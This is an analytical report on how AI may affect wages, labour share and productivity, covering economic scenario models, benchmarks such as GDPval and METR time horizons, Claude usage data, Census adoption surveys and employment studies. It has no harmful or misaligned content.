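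In this version, money that owners save disappears. Imas then adds investment, which is normally 15 percent of output. Investment would have to exceed half of output to prevent a slump after such a fall in the labour share, which he considers unrealistic. If interest rates can't fall far enough to encourage that much investment, output drops to about 37.

Yet the extreme scenario seems to need roughly that much investment, at least if its capital is long-lived. Its labour share also falls only to 45 percent, and at that share, using Imas's numbers, investment of about 25 percent of output would be enough to keep output from shrinking. So a shortage of demand looks unlikely while firms are still building the machines. The risk would be greater once they had built most of them, or if investors lost confidence halfway.

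Imas thinks AI probably won't shrink the economy. For that to happen, the labour share would have to fall very far and quickly, rich people would have to stop finding new things to buy, and governments would have to do nothing. But he expects weak demand to keep growth towards the lower end of forecasts. He suggests a public investment fund, like Alaska's, that gives everyone a share of capital income.

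He also describes an earlier model by Benzell and colleagues, "Robots Are Us", in which the problem is too little saving. Young people save out of their wages, so when automation lowers wages they save less, and the capital stock shrinks. Older people who already own capital gain, but later generations end up poorer. Which of the two problems is more likely depends on who saves, so predicting it requires a model with separate households.

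### When robots can do the other jobs

The large wage gains outside cognitive work depend on AI not doing that work. Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, which is largely why their analysis stops in 2030. If robots could do the work of electricians and cooks, displaced office workers would have no other jobs to move into.

Korinek and Suh (2024) study that case in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines take over harder tasks each year. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. At some point there are more workers per remaining task than machines per automated task, so some workers have to compete directly with machines. Everyone's wage then falls to what a machine earns for the same work.

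This can happen well before full automation. With the starting capital stock in their simulations, it happens when machines can do 82 percent of tasks. Their parameters imply that the wage then drops to about 36 percent of its starting level and stays there, while output eventually grows by 18 percent a year.

Investment can prevent the collapse if some harder tasks always remain, because more machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Wages then depend on a race between automation and saving. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the formula for the long run gives:

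| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Wage growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation is good for wages up to a rate of 9 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the past rate was 1.7 percent. The extreme scenario averages about 9 percent between mid-2026 and 2030, with most of the automation near the end. But the table assumes that people will eventually save 56 percent of output. With ordinary saving, automation would start to hurt wages at a much slower pace.

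A collapse in wages can also be temporary. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, AI quickly automates a large block of work and then slows down. Wages fall sharply but recover after about nine years, once enough new capital has made workers scarce again. The outlook is worse if the supply of land and minerals is fixed and their owners receive 10 percent of income. Wages then peak after ten years even when automation is slow. Reserving some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, could help if there were enough such jobs.

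Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, appears more hopeful. He assumes that computers can eventually do all work, including physical work, and that computing power keeps growing. Wages then depend on the cost of the computing that could replace a worker. If an AI system needs $30,000 of computing a year to do a bookkeeper's job, no firm will pay a bookkeeper more than that. The wage stays above zero because computing always has other valuable uses, but it stops rising with output, so the labour share falls towards zero.

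That could take years. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can do about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains therefore have tens of thousands to millions of times as much computing power as the world's computers. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI recently estimated, computers would catch up in roughly 12 to 17 years. Better software would shorten this by reducing the computing needed for each job.

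Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to, and earn their old wages. But the proof compares full automation with an economy that has no computing. Korinek and Suh's model gives the same result for that comparison, since a fully automated economy pays people what an economy without machines would. With their parameters, today's wage is 2.8 times that amount, because machines already do some tasks and make the remaining work more valuable. The two models therefore agree about full automation and differ mainly in what they compare it with.

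In their reply to Restrepo, *Discussion* (2025), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian also doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that scarce materials could still limit growth, and that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to change how society divides income. If that happened, models that assume workers earn the value of what they produce would not predict their pay.

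The path to full automation also matters to people working now. If computing power is the bottleneck, Restrepo finds that firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If the bottleneck is finding out how to make AI do each task, a breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of everyone who did that task, while people whose work AI can't yet do earn large premiums. Thompson and colleagues expect computing power to limit the automation of some tasks and missing AI abilities to limit the automation of others. AI researchers could say which tasks belong in which group, and so which workers are most at risk of a sudden pay cut.

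## Can tests and usage records of AI systems supply the numbers the models need?

Most of the inputs to the 2026 scenarios are assumptions, but three of them describe AI systems: the share of tasks affected, the gain per task, and the automation share, which is the share of AI use in which AI does the task outright. AI researchers already collect a lot of evidence on all three, but rarely in the units economists need. Someone has to convert it, and the conversion can change the answer more than a new generation of AI models does.

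### Ratings and records of use

Eloundou and colleagues, whose ratings Acemoglu used, called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Such ratings cost little to collect and cover every occupation, including those where nobody uses AI yet. But they depend heavily on how much weight the rater gives to software that nobody has built. Korinek and colleagues chose affected shares of 20, 30 and 50 percent for 2030 because these are near the low end, middle and high end of the ratings. The same ratings are therefore compatible with all three scenarios.

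The starting value for 2026 comes from Massenkoff and McCrory's measure of observed exposure, the share of an occupation's working time spent on tasks for which people already make significant use of Claude at work. Tasks on which Claude only assists count half. The average is 22 percent in cognitive occupations, 1 percent in the others, and 14 percent overall.

This is evidence of what people do, but it mixes AI's ability with its adoption, which the scenario model keeps separate. A task that AI could do well counts as zero until people start using Claude for it, so slow adoption looks like a lack of ability. The model then multiplies the result by the diffusion share, which partly counts slow adoption twice. The half weight for tasks on which AI assists also fits the model poorly, because the model includes such tasks in full in the affected share. If they made up half of the exposed time,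 counting them fully would raise the starting share from 14 to about 19 percent. Korinek and colleagues call the 14 percent conservative.

### Tests on paid work

Tests could narrow the range between observed use and ratings, especially if they use work that someone has paid for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI built from such work. It covers 44 knowledge occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. According to *GDPval*, the occupations together earn $3 trillion a year, and a task takes an expert seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same field compare the AI's work with the expert's, without knowing which is which.

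Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, from September 2025. Its work was as good as the expert's or better in 47.6 percent of comparisons on 220 tasks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks*. Its results varied widely by file format. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives it a win rate of 48 percent on slide presentations and 14 percent on plain text.

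Scores were rising roughly linearly at the time, so today's models must do considerably better. Some later results are harder to use. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* put Claude Opus 4.8 first with 1,890 points and GPT-5.5 second with 1,769. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, and a lead of 121 points means graders should prefer the first model's work about two times in three. An economist can't tell from these ratings how often a client would accept either model's work in place of a person's.

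The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on complete freelance projects, for which they must deliver the finished product. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, worth more than $140,000 in total. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects in which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The highest rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026).

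In the autumn of 2025, the best AI systems matched professionals on nearly half of the GDPval tasks and on one in forty of the freelance projects. Both tests use real work and human judges, so most of the difference must come from the kind of work and what counts as finished. Neither result, therefore, represents the whole economy.

The automation rate also counts every project equally, whereas economists weight tasks by pay. Scale AI puts the median project at $200, but the average is about $600, so a few large projects account for much of the value. If the roughly 39 projects that AI completed were worth $200 each, AI did only about 5 percent of the work by value.

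Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both tests to correlate with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores wouldn't show that AI can do a whole job.

Epoch AI has tried to include more of the surrounding work. According to Stewart, it gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, and the models had to find the background information themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November newer models still fell short of the standard for an employee. Forecasters need to know whether an article that meets two thirds of the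 criteria would save an editor, say, half a day or would be quicker to rewrite from scratch.

Tests can also help estimate how the affected share changes over time. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks. They found that AI improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. This supports the smooth curves that Korinek and colleagues use. However, the sample contains only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so it is better evidence about how fast AI improves at such tasks than about their share of the economy.

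### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures AI ability by the length of the tasks that AI can finish. It pays skilled professionals to do each task, averages the times of their successful attempts, and fits a curve relating those times to an AI agent's chance of success. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

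By early 2026, the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) took people eight hours or longer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported results from new tasks, some much longer and more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

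The growth rate of METR’s time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 if the human completion times are systematically wrong. At the current pace, the horizons grow by that factor in about four months.

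A bigger difficulty is that a time horizon doesn't measure the share of tasks a system can complete. The median project in the Remote Labor Index takes a professional 11.5 hours, about the same as the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. That model should have finished about half of the projects if only length mattered, but the best system in July finished 16.1 percent. METR's standard tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers a computer can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

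The November update included some work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models a year ago were clearly inadequate at these tasks, but newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are borderline.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap using the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. His extrapolation of METR's results gives a length 33 times what OpenAI found on its own employees' work, and 41 times what Google found. Such long extrapolations are uncertain. But if task length doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 corresponds to a delay of only 18 months. Naam thinks the gap is widening, and the delay would be longer if that continues.

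To turn a horizon into an affected share of work, economists would need to know how people's paid hours divide between tasks of different lengths and kinds. Suppose 30 percent of an occupation's hours go to tasks with checkable answers, and none of these tasks takes more than a week. Once the horizon is well past a week, AI could do the work in that 30 percent. Extending the horizon to a year would not increase the share unless AI also got better at the other 70 percent.

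### What a task really saves

Estimates of the gain per task come in different units, which makes them look closer together than they are, so the table converts them to log gains. The first three rows are the trials used by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel.

| Evidence | Result | Log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agents | 14% more problems solved an hour | 0.13 |
| Office workers writing short documents | 40% less time | 0.51 |
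| Programmers on a small job | 56% less time | 0.82 |
| Starting values of the 2026 scenarios | 35 to 57% more output per hour | 0.30–0.45 |
| Conversations with Claude | About five times as much output per hour | 1.6 |

The starting values come from trials and leading firms. The last figure comes from Tamkin and McCrory, who had Claude read conversations and estimate how long each task would take with and without AI. With the mid-2026 values for the other inputs, a log gain of 1.6 would mean AI had already raised TFP by 1.3 percent since 2024, more than a normal year's growth, while the starting values give the 0.25 to 0.4 percent calculated earlier.

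Much of the work on a task happens outside the chat window. Suppose a memo takes 100 minutes to write without AI and the conversation with Claude takes 20, so the record shows a fivefold gain, or a log gain of 1.6. The writer also spends 10 minutes beforehand finding the documents Claude needs and 15 minutes afterwards checking and correcting the text. One memo in five is unusable and she has to write it herself, which adds 20 minutes on average. The memo then takes 65 minutes, and the log gain is ln(100/65), or 0.43. These figures are invented, but they show that ordinary amounts of checking and failure can reduce the log gain from 1.6 to the range that Korinek and colleagues use.

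People also choose which tasks to bring to Claude. Someone who has learned that it is bad at her firm's tax forms stops asking about them, so the records contain mostly tasks that suit it. This doesn't distort a forecast that applies the gain only to those tasks. But in the substantial scenario, AI use grows from 10 to 40 percent of occasions. If the first tenth saves 0.45 and each further tenth saves 0.05 less than the one before, the average saving at 40 percent is 0.375. The scenario assumes that the gain per task rises to 0.45 over the same period, so AI would have to improve enough to more than offset its spread to less suitable work.

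Workplace trials avoid several of these problems because they count finished work per hour, and those hours include time spent on checking and failures. But many measure the effect of giving workers access to AI rather than the gain on each task done with it. If the customer-service agents had used their assistant on only half their calls, the log gain on those calls would have been about 0.28 instead of 0.13.

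Workers' own estimates of the time AI saves them can't replace measurements. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards thought it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but nobody has shown that people have become better at judging the time they save. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as another approach. Researchers could easily repeat that analysis for every new model, although a transcript leaves out the same minutes as a chat record.

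### Who does the work

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, is the main source for the automation share. It sorts conversations by how the user and Claude divide the work. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task and takes the result, or only passes back information such as error messages. It counts as augmentation if the user revises the result with Claude, or asks Claude to explain something or check the user's own work.

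These labels produced the figures given earlier, about half automation in the chat application and three quarters through the programming interface. The figures differ partly because a person using the chat application reads each answer and can reply, whereas a company's software sends requests through the programming interface, often thousands of similar ones, and usually nobody is there to reply. Companies are also more likely to write such software for tasks they want to hand over completely.

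The labels describe the conversation, but the model needs data on who gets paid for the task. A lawyer might paste a contract into the chat, ask for a review and leave, which looks like automation. If she then spends 40 minutes checking the review, she still earns much of the pay for the task. A manager might spend an hour with Claude refining a report that he would once have paid an analyst to write. The index would label that augmentation, although the analyst has lost the work.

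Averaging the two percentages also requires weights. The automation share would be about 63 percent if the chat application and the programming interface handled equal amounts of work, valued at what people would have charged for it. Conversation counts don't provide these weights, because one request might replace ten seconds of someone's work and another a whole day.

The choice of weights affects the forecast for workers. Under the approximate formulas of Korinek and colleagues, lowering the automation share from 75 to 50 percent in the substantial scenario would reduce the fall in the labour share from about 6 to 4 percent and increase the gain in the average wage from 2.4 to 3.1 percent.

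### From a test score to a productivity figure

Forecasting from a test result takes many assumptions. Suppose a marketing firm buys designs from freelance graphic designers for $200 each, the median price in the Remote Labor Index. It could have an AI agent attempt each design first. Each attempt costs $30, including $10 for computing and $20 for an employee to spend half an hour inspecting the result. If the design isn't good enough, the firm still pays a designer the full $200.

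If AI succeeds at 16.1 percent of designs, the firm saves 0.161 × $200 − $30, or about $2 per design. At the October 2025 success rate of 2.5 percent, it would have lost $25 per design. If the success rate doubles from 16.1 to 32.2 percent, the saving rises to $34, about 16 times as much. A test score can therefore improve for a long time without any economic effect, and then a similar improvement can matter a great deal. In this example, the firm breaks even at a success rate of 15 percent, which is the $30 cost of an attempt divided by the $200 cost of a designer.

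The firm would do better if it could guess which designs suit AI. To get from there to a figure for the whole occupation takes these numbers:

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI's success rate on all designs | 16.1% | Remote Labor Index, July 2026 |
| Designs on which firms find it worth trying AI | 25% | Assumed |
| AI's success rate on those | 50% | Assumed; this includes about three quarters of all its successes |
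| Designers' paid work that consists of such projects | 60% | Assumed; the rest is meetings, revisions and so on |
| Suitable occasions on which firms actually use AI | 20% | Modest scenario for 2030 |

An attempt now leads to an average cost of $30 + 0.5 × $200, or $130, which is 35 percent below the designer's price. In the language of the models, the affected share is 0.60 × 0.25, or 15 percent, and the gain per task is 0.43 in logs. The saving for the occupation as a whole is:

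0.15 × 0.20 × 0.35 ≈ 0.01

The calculation converts a test score of 16 percent into a productivity gain of 1 percent. Only the first number in the table comes from a test of AI, and the result is sensitive to the others. If inspecting a design takes an hour instead of half an hour, the gain falls to 0.75 percent. If a failed attempt still saves the designer a quarter of her work, and she lowers her price accordingly, the gain rises to 1.4 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that combining a model with an expert's review can be faster and cheaper than an expert working alone. Most published scores come without such a calculation.

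### A test built for economists

A better test would measure the numbers assumed in the models, starting from paid hours rather than from tasks that are easy to grade. Workers in an occupation could keep diaries for a few weeks, and researchers would then draw tasks from the diaries in proportion to pay. The sample would include meetings, phone calls and other work that AI can't yet attempt, because without them researchers can't calculate what share of the occupation's work AI can do.

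The researchers would assign each task at random to a person working alone, a person using AI, or an AI agent whose work a person inspects. Experts would accept or reject the results without knowing who had produced them. For each accepted result, the researchers would add up everything it cost, including computing, the time people spent on instructions and inspection, and the attempts that failed. These measurements correspond fairly directly to the inputs of the models:

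| Measurement | Input |
|---|---|
| Share of paid hours on which AI lowers the total cost of an accepted result | Affected share |
| How far that cost falls | Gain per task |
| Share of those hours on which an inspected agent is cheaper than a person using AI, less the time spent inspecting | Automation share |
| Hours on which AI doesn't help | Possible weak links |

Tests of reliability should record more than a success rate. METR runs each agent six times on every task, which shows whether the agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. Failures that always happen on the same tasks cost firms less, because firms can learn not to give the agent those tasks. Tests should also record defects that the inspector missed. If one in twenty of the accepted designs in the example had a flaw that later cost the firm $1,000, the average saving per attempt would fall from $70 to $45.

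Such a test would be expensive for AI research, but not for economic statistics. GDPval has 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations. Having experts do all 1,320 without AI would take about 9,200 hours, or $920,000 at $100 an hour, and researchers could reuse the results for each new model. If the log gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.8, a sample of that size would measure the average gain to within about 0.04. For a single occupation, the margin would be almost 0.3, too wide to distinguish the starting values of the modest and extreme scenarios. Forecasts for particular occupations would therefore require several hundred tasks in each.

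Assigning tasks one at a time can't show how AI affects the work people still do themselves. Measuring that would require some workers to use AI for several months while others did without it, with both groups continuing their diaries. A lawyer who no longer reads contracts herself may need longer to prepare for a meeting about them, and that extra time would appear in her diary but not in a test of contract review.

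## What do data on firms, jobs and productivity show, and what is missing?

No one has yet run a test like that, so forecasters mostly judge AI's effects from ordinary economic statistics. These show that firms are adopting AI quickly and investors are spending heavily on it. The effects on jobs and productivity are still too small, or too hard to separate from those of other causes, to tell which forecast is proving accurate.

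### One firm in four

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said yes, and two years later about 10 percent did, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). The question covered only AI used to produce goods or services until November 2025, when the bureau broadened it to any business function and the figure jumped to about 17 percent. By 1 November 2026 it had reached 25.0 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

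Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that the wording changed again on 19 October, when the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" because of an executive order. The first two results after the change were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, close to the 24.6 percent before it, so the change seems to have confused few respondents.

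These figures count every firm equally, whatever its size, but larger firms are more likely to use AI. In the six surveys to early October, an average of 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, therefore also weights firms by employment. In the winter of 2025–26, 18 percent of firms used AI, and they employed 32 percent of workers. Use also varies by industry. In May, 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with only about 14 percent of retailers, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

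Many of these firms use AI for very little. In the same working paper, 57 percent of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

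Other sources give very different adoption rates because they count different things. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, collects 2025 estimates ranging from 9 to 78 percent of businesses. The highest comes from the American executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, who were also asked about technologies such as robots and self-driving vehicles. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses using Ramp, an expense-management company, were paying for AI by September 2026, but Ramp's customers aren't typical. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, finds that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in late 2025, when 18 percent of firms reported using AI. Some of those people work for large firms, and others use AI that their employer hasn't formally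 adopted.

The diffusion share differs from these figures because it counts occasions when AI could be used, instead of firms or people. Korinek and colleagues put it at 10 percent for mid-2026. By then about 21 percent of firms used AI, and if the winter ratio between the shares of workers and firms still held, those firms employed about 38 percent of workers. A 10 percent diffusion share would then imply that these firms used AI on roughly a quarter of the occasions when they could.

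The share of firms using AI has been rising by about 8 percentage points a year. If that continues until the start of 2030, and firms use AI no more intensively than now, the diffusion share will reach about 23 percent. The modest scenario assumes 20 percent, the substantial one 40 percent and the extreme one 60 percent. Reaching the substantial or extreme scenario therefore depends mostly on how intensively firms use AI, which a yes-or-no question doesn't measure.

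### Is this fast or slow?

The spread of AI and the spread of electricity are measured differently, which makes AI look faster in comparison. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, a quarter of American firms use AI, but the Census question counts any use, however small. In 1900, a similar question about electricity would have counted a factory with a single electric lamp. The dates usually given for electricity refer instead to its share of factories' power. American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s, but it didn't overtake steam until around 1920, and the transition lasted until the 1940s (Rinehart 2026).

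In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how quickly AI has its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They still expect those abilities to keep improving quickly. If they are right, better AI systems alone won't bring about the extreme scenario by 2030.

The Census series gives them some support. AI systems improved a great deal between November 2025 and November 2026, but adoption rose gradually, by one to three percentage points a quarter. This is weak evidence, though, because a firm that used AI for emails last year and now uses it to run most of its accounts department would have answered yes both times.

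There is also some evidence that reorganising lowers productivity at first. Goldschlag cites a study of American manufacturers by McElheran and colleagues, in which AI lowered labour productivity in the short term and raised it later, a pattern economists call a productivity J-curve. The study covers industrial AI, and office software may be easier to adopt.

New firms could weaken the argument, because they have no old procedures to change. Goldschlag expects the most radical changes to come from production systems designed around AI from the start, and Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more. No one has yet shown that such firms are growing fast enough to raise the economy-wide diffusion share.

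### Investment and productivity

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists reviewed the American evidence, mostly as it stood in June 2026 (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). The clearest effect they found was a sharp rise in spending on data centres and their equipment. Building a data centre counts towards GDP even if nobody ever makes good use of it, so we can learn little from this spending about whether AI raises productivity.

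The boom has also raised the prices of memory chips and some other inputs to data centres. Software costs more too, perhaps partly because it now includes AI features. These increases have pushed up overall inflation. Rising chip prices are a sign that investors can't add AI capital freely at the old cost. In the scenario model, a low elasticity of capital supply turns a gain for workers into a loss. But a shortage that lasts only until manufacturers expand would affect wages in 2030 much less than a permanent one.

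American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think the causes mostly predate generative AI and that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, about nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. Their productivity forecast is close to the modest scenario, in which GDP is 1.6 percent higher by 2030.

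Workers report larger gains. In a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming that Goldschlag cites, they reported time savings from generative AI equal to 1.4 percent of all working hours in late 2024. If they had used all of that time to produce more, TFP would have risen by 0.6 × 1.4, or about 0.8 percent. That increase is at least twice what the task-accounting formula gives for mid-2026, when AI was better and more people used it. Workers may overestimate their savings, as the programmers in METR's trial did, or they may not use the saved time to do more work.

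Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, find that measured gains from AI at American firms lag behind the gains executives perceive, and that they come mainly from innovation and higher demand, not from cutting costs. Task accounting counts only cost savings, so it would miss the value of new products. But a firm that uses AI for marketing may only win customers from a rival, which raises its own sales without raising the economy's output. Researchers would need data on rivals as well to tell whether a firm's extra sales add to total output.

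### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They combined payroll records from ADP with ratings of each occupation's exposure to AI, and compared employment in more and less exposed occupations as generative AI spread. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, they found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Older workers saw little effect. A later version, which Goldschlag cites, gives a decline of 16 percent after allowing for shocks to whole firms.

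A relative decline of 13 percent compares the change in employment in the exposed occupations with the change in the others, so it isn't the share of these workers who lost their jobs. If employment fell from 100 to 92 in the exposed occupations and rose from 100 to 106 in the others, the relative decline would be 13 percent, because 92 is 13 percent less than 106.

Accounting for differences between firms matters because a software company with many young programmers may be shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing occupations within the same firm removes that problem, but it doesn't rule out other causes that affect occupations exposed to AI in every firm, such as a change in remote work.

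Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether their firms had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing these workers, one would expect larger declines at the firms that use it. This is a serious objection to the view that AI caused the decline, but AI could still be a cause. Employees sometimes use AI at firms that haven't formally adopted it, so some firms counted as non-adopters may be users. Firms that don't use AI may also hire less because they expect it to do the work soon, or because they are losing business to rivals that use it.

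Later American studies, which Goldschlag summarises, disagree about the cause:

- Iscenko and Curto Millet, using job advertisements, and Frank and colleagues, using career profiles and unemployment claims, find that exposed jobs began to decline before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.
- Lambert and Schindler find that working from home predicts the fall in early-career hiring better than AI adoption does.
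- Hosseini and Lichtinger find that firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI reduced their hiring of juniors.
- Stevens finds that businesses that relied on online freelance marketplaces spent less there as they spent more on AI.

A decline that began before ChatGPT must have started for some other reason, although AI could have prolonged or deepened it. The study of freelance spending comes closest to showing AI replacing paid work directly, because it tracks spending on both freelancers and AI at the same firm. But it covers only Ramp's customers, and most payroll studies leave out freelancers. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations.

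Pay in exposed jobs hasn't fallen. Karger and colleagues note that wages rose in the American occupations where young people's employment fell, which could mean that firms are keeping fewer but more experienced workers. This pattern also fits the scenario model's assumption that pay adjusts slowly, so weaker demand for workers leads to a lack of jobs before it lowers pay.

### The missing white-collar jobs

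A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US looks at a much larger group, white-collar workers. Its main result, as described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to firms hiring fewer people, not to layoffs.

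The 1.5 million figure depends on extending the old trend for seven years. If white-collar employment growth had slowed by about 0.7 percentage points a year since 2019 for reasons other than AI, that would explain the whole gap. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Job advertisements provide more specific evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the share of entry-level postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed.

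The scenario model gives a rough idea of how much of the gap AI could explain. In its substantial scenario, AI automates 9 percent of human work by 2030 and displaces about 2.5 percent of workers. The model's starting values imply that AI had automated 0.7 to 1 percent of work by mid-2026. If displacement is proportional to automation, AI had by then displaced 0.2 to 0.3 percent of some 160 million workers, or 300,000 to 500,000 people. That would be between a fifth and a third of the missing jobs. This calculation relies on the model's assumptions, so it can't confirm them, but it suggests they would have to be badly wrong for AI to have caused the whole gap.

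Firms rarely report that AI has changed their employment. When the Census Bureau asked in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their employment over the previous six months, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease and 95.7 percent no change. These answers don't rule out slower hiring, because a manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled may not think of that as AI reducing employment. The survey figures also measure the share of firms affected, not the number of jobs.

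In the same survey, firms that use AI in more functions and spend more on adapting their operations to it are more likely to report job cuts. Once *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* accounts for those two factors, firms whose workers use AI for more tasks are no more likely to report cuts. If the two factors cause the cuts, job losses could grow faster than the number of firms using AI as use deepens.

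### When the scenarios separate

Korinek and colleagues say the small effects so far could mean either that the economy is in the modest scenario or that it is at the very beginning of a more extreme one.

The task-accounting formula shows why the scenarios separate mostly after 2027. Suppose the product of its inputs grows by a constant percentage each year, from the starting values for mid-2026 to those assumed for 2030. These aren't the model's own paths, but they show roughly how much AI would have raised TFP since 2024 (in percent):

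| By the end of | Modest | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2027 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 2028 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| 2029 | 0.7 | 14.4 |

At the end of 2026, the two scenarios differ by about a third of one percent. American TFP growth often changes by more than a percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, so no one could see this difference. During 2028, TFP in the extreme scenario would grow about three percentage points faster than normal. That would be easy to see, but statisticians wouldn't publish the full-year figures until 2029.

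The scenarios' inputs would diverge sooner. On the same assumption, the diffusion share at the end of 2027 would be about 13 percent in the modest scenario and 22 percent in the extreme one, so a survey that measured it well could give about a year's warning. The unemployment rate would probably be less useful, because in the substantial scenario it is only 0.8 percentage points higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, a smaller rise than in a mild recession.

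### What GDP leaves out

Even perfect GDP statistics would miss part of AI's effect, because GDP mostly counts what people pay for. If a tenant uses a free chatbot to write to her landlord instead of paying a lawyer $100, GDP falls by $100 even though she still gets her letter. Korinek and colleagues assign no value to AI use at home, because GDP largely excludes it.

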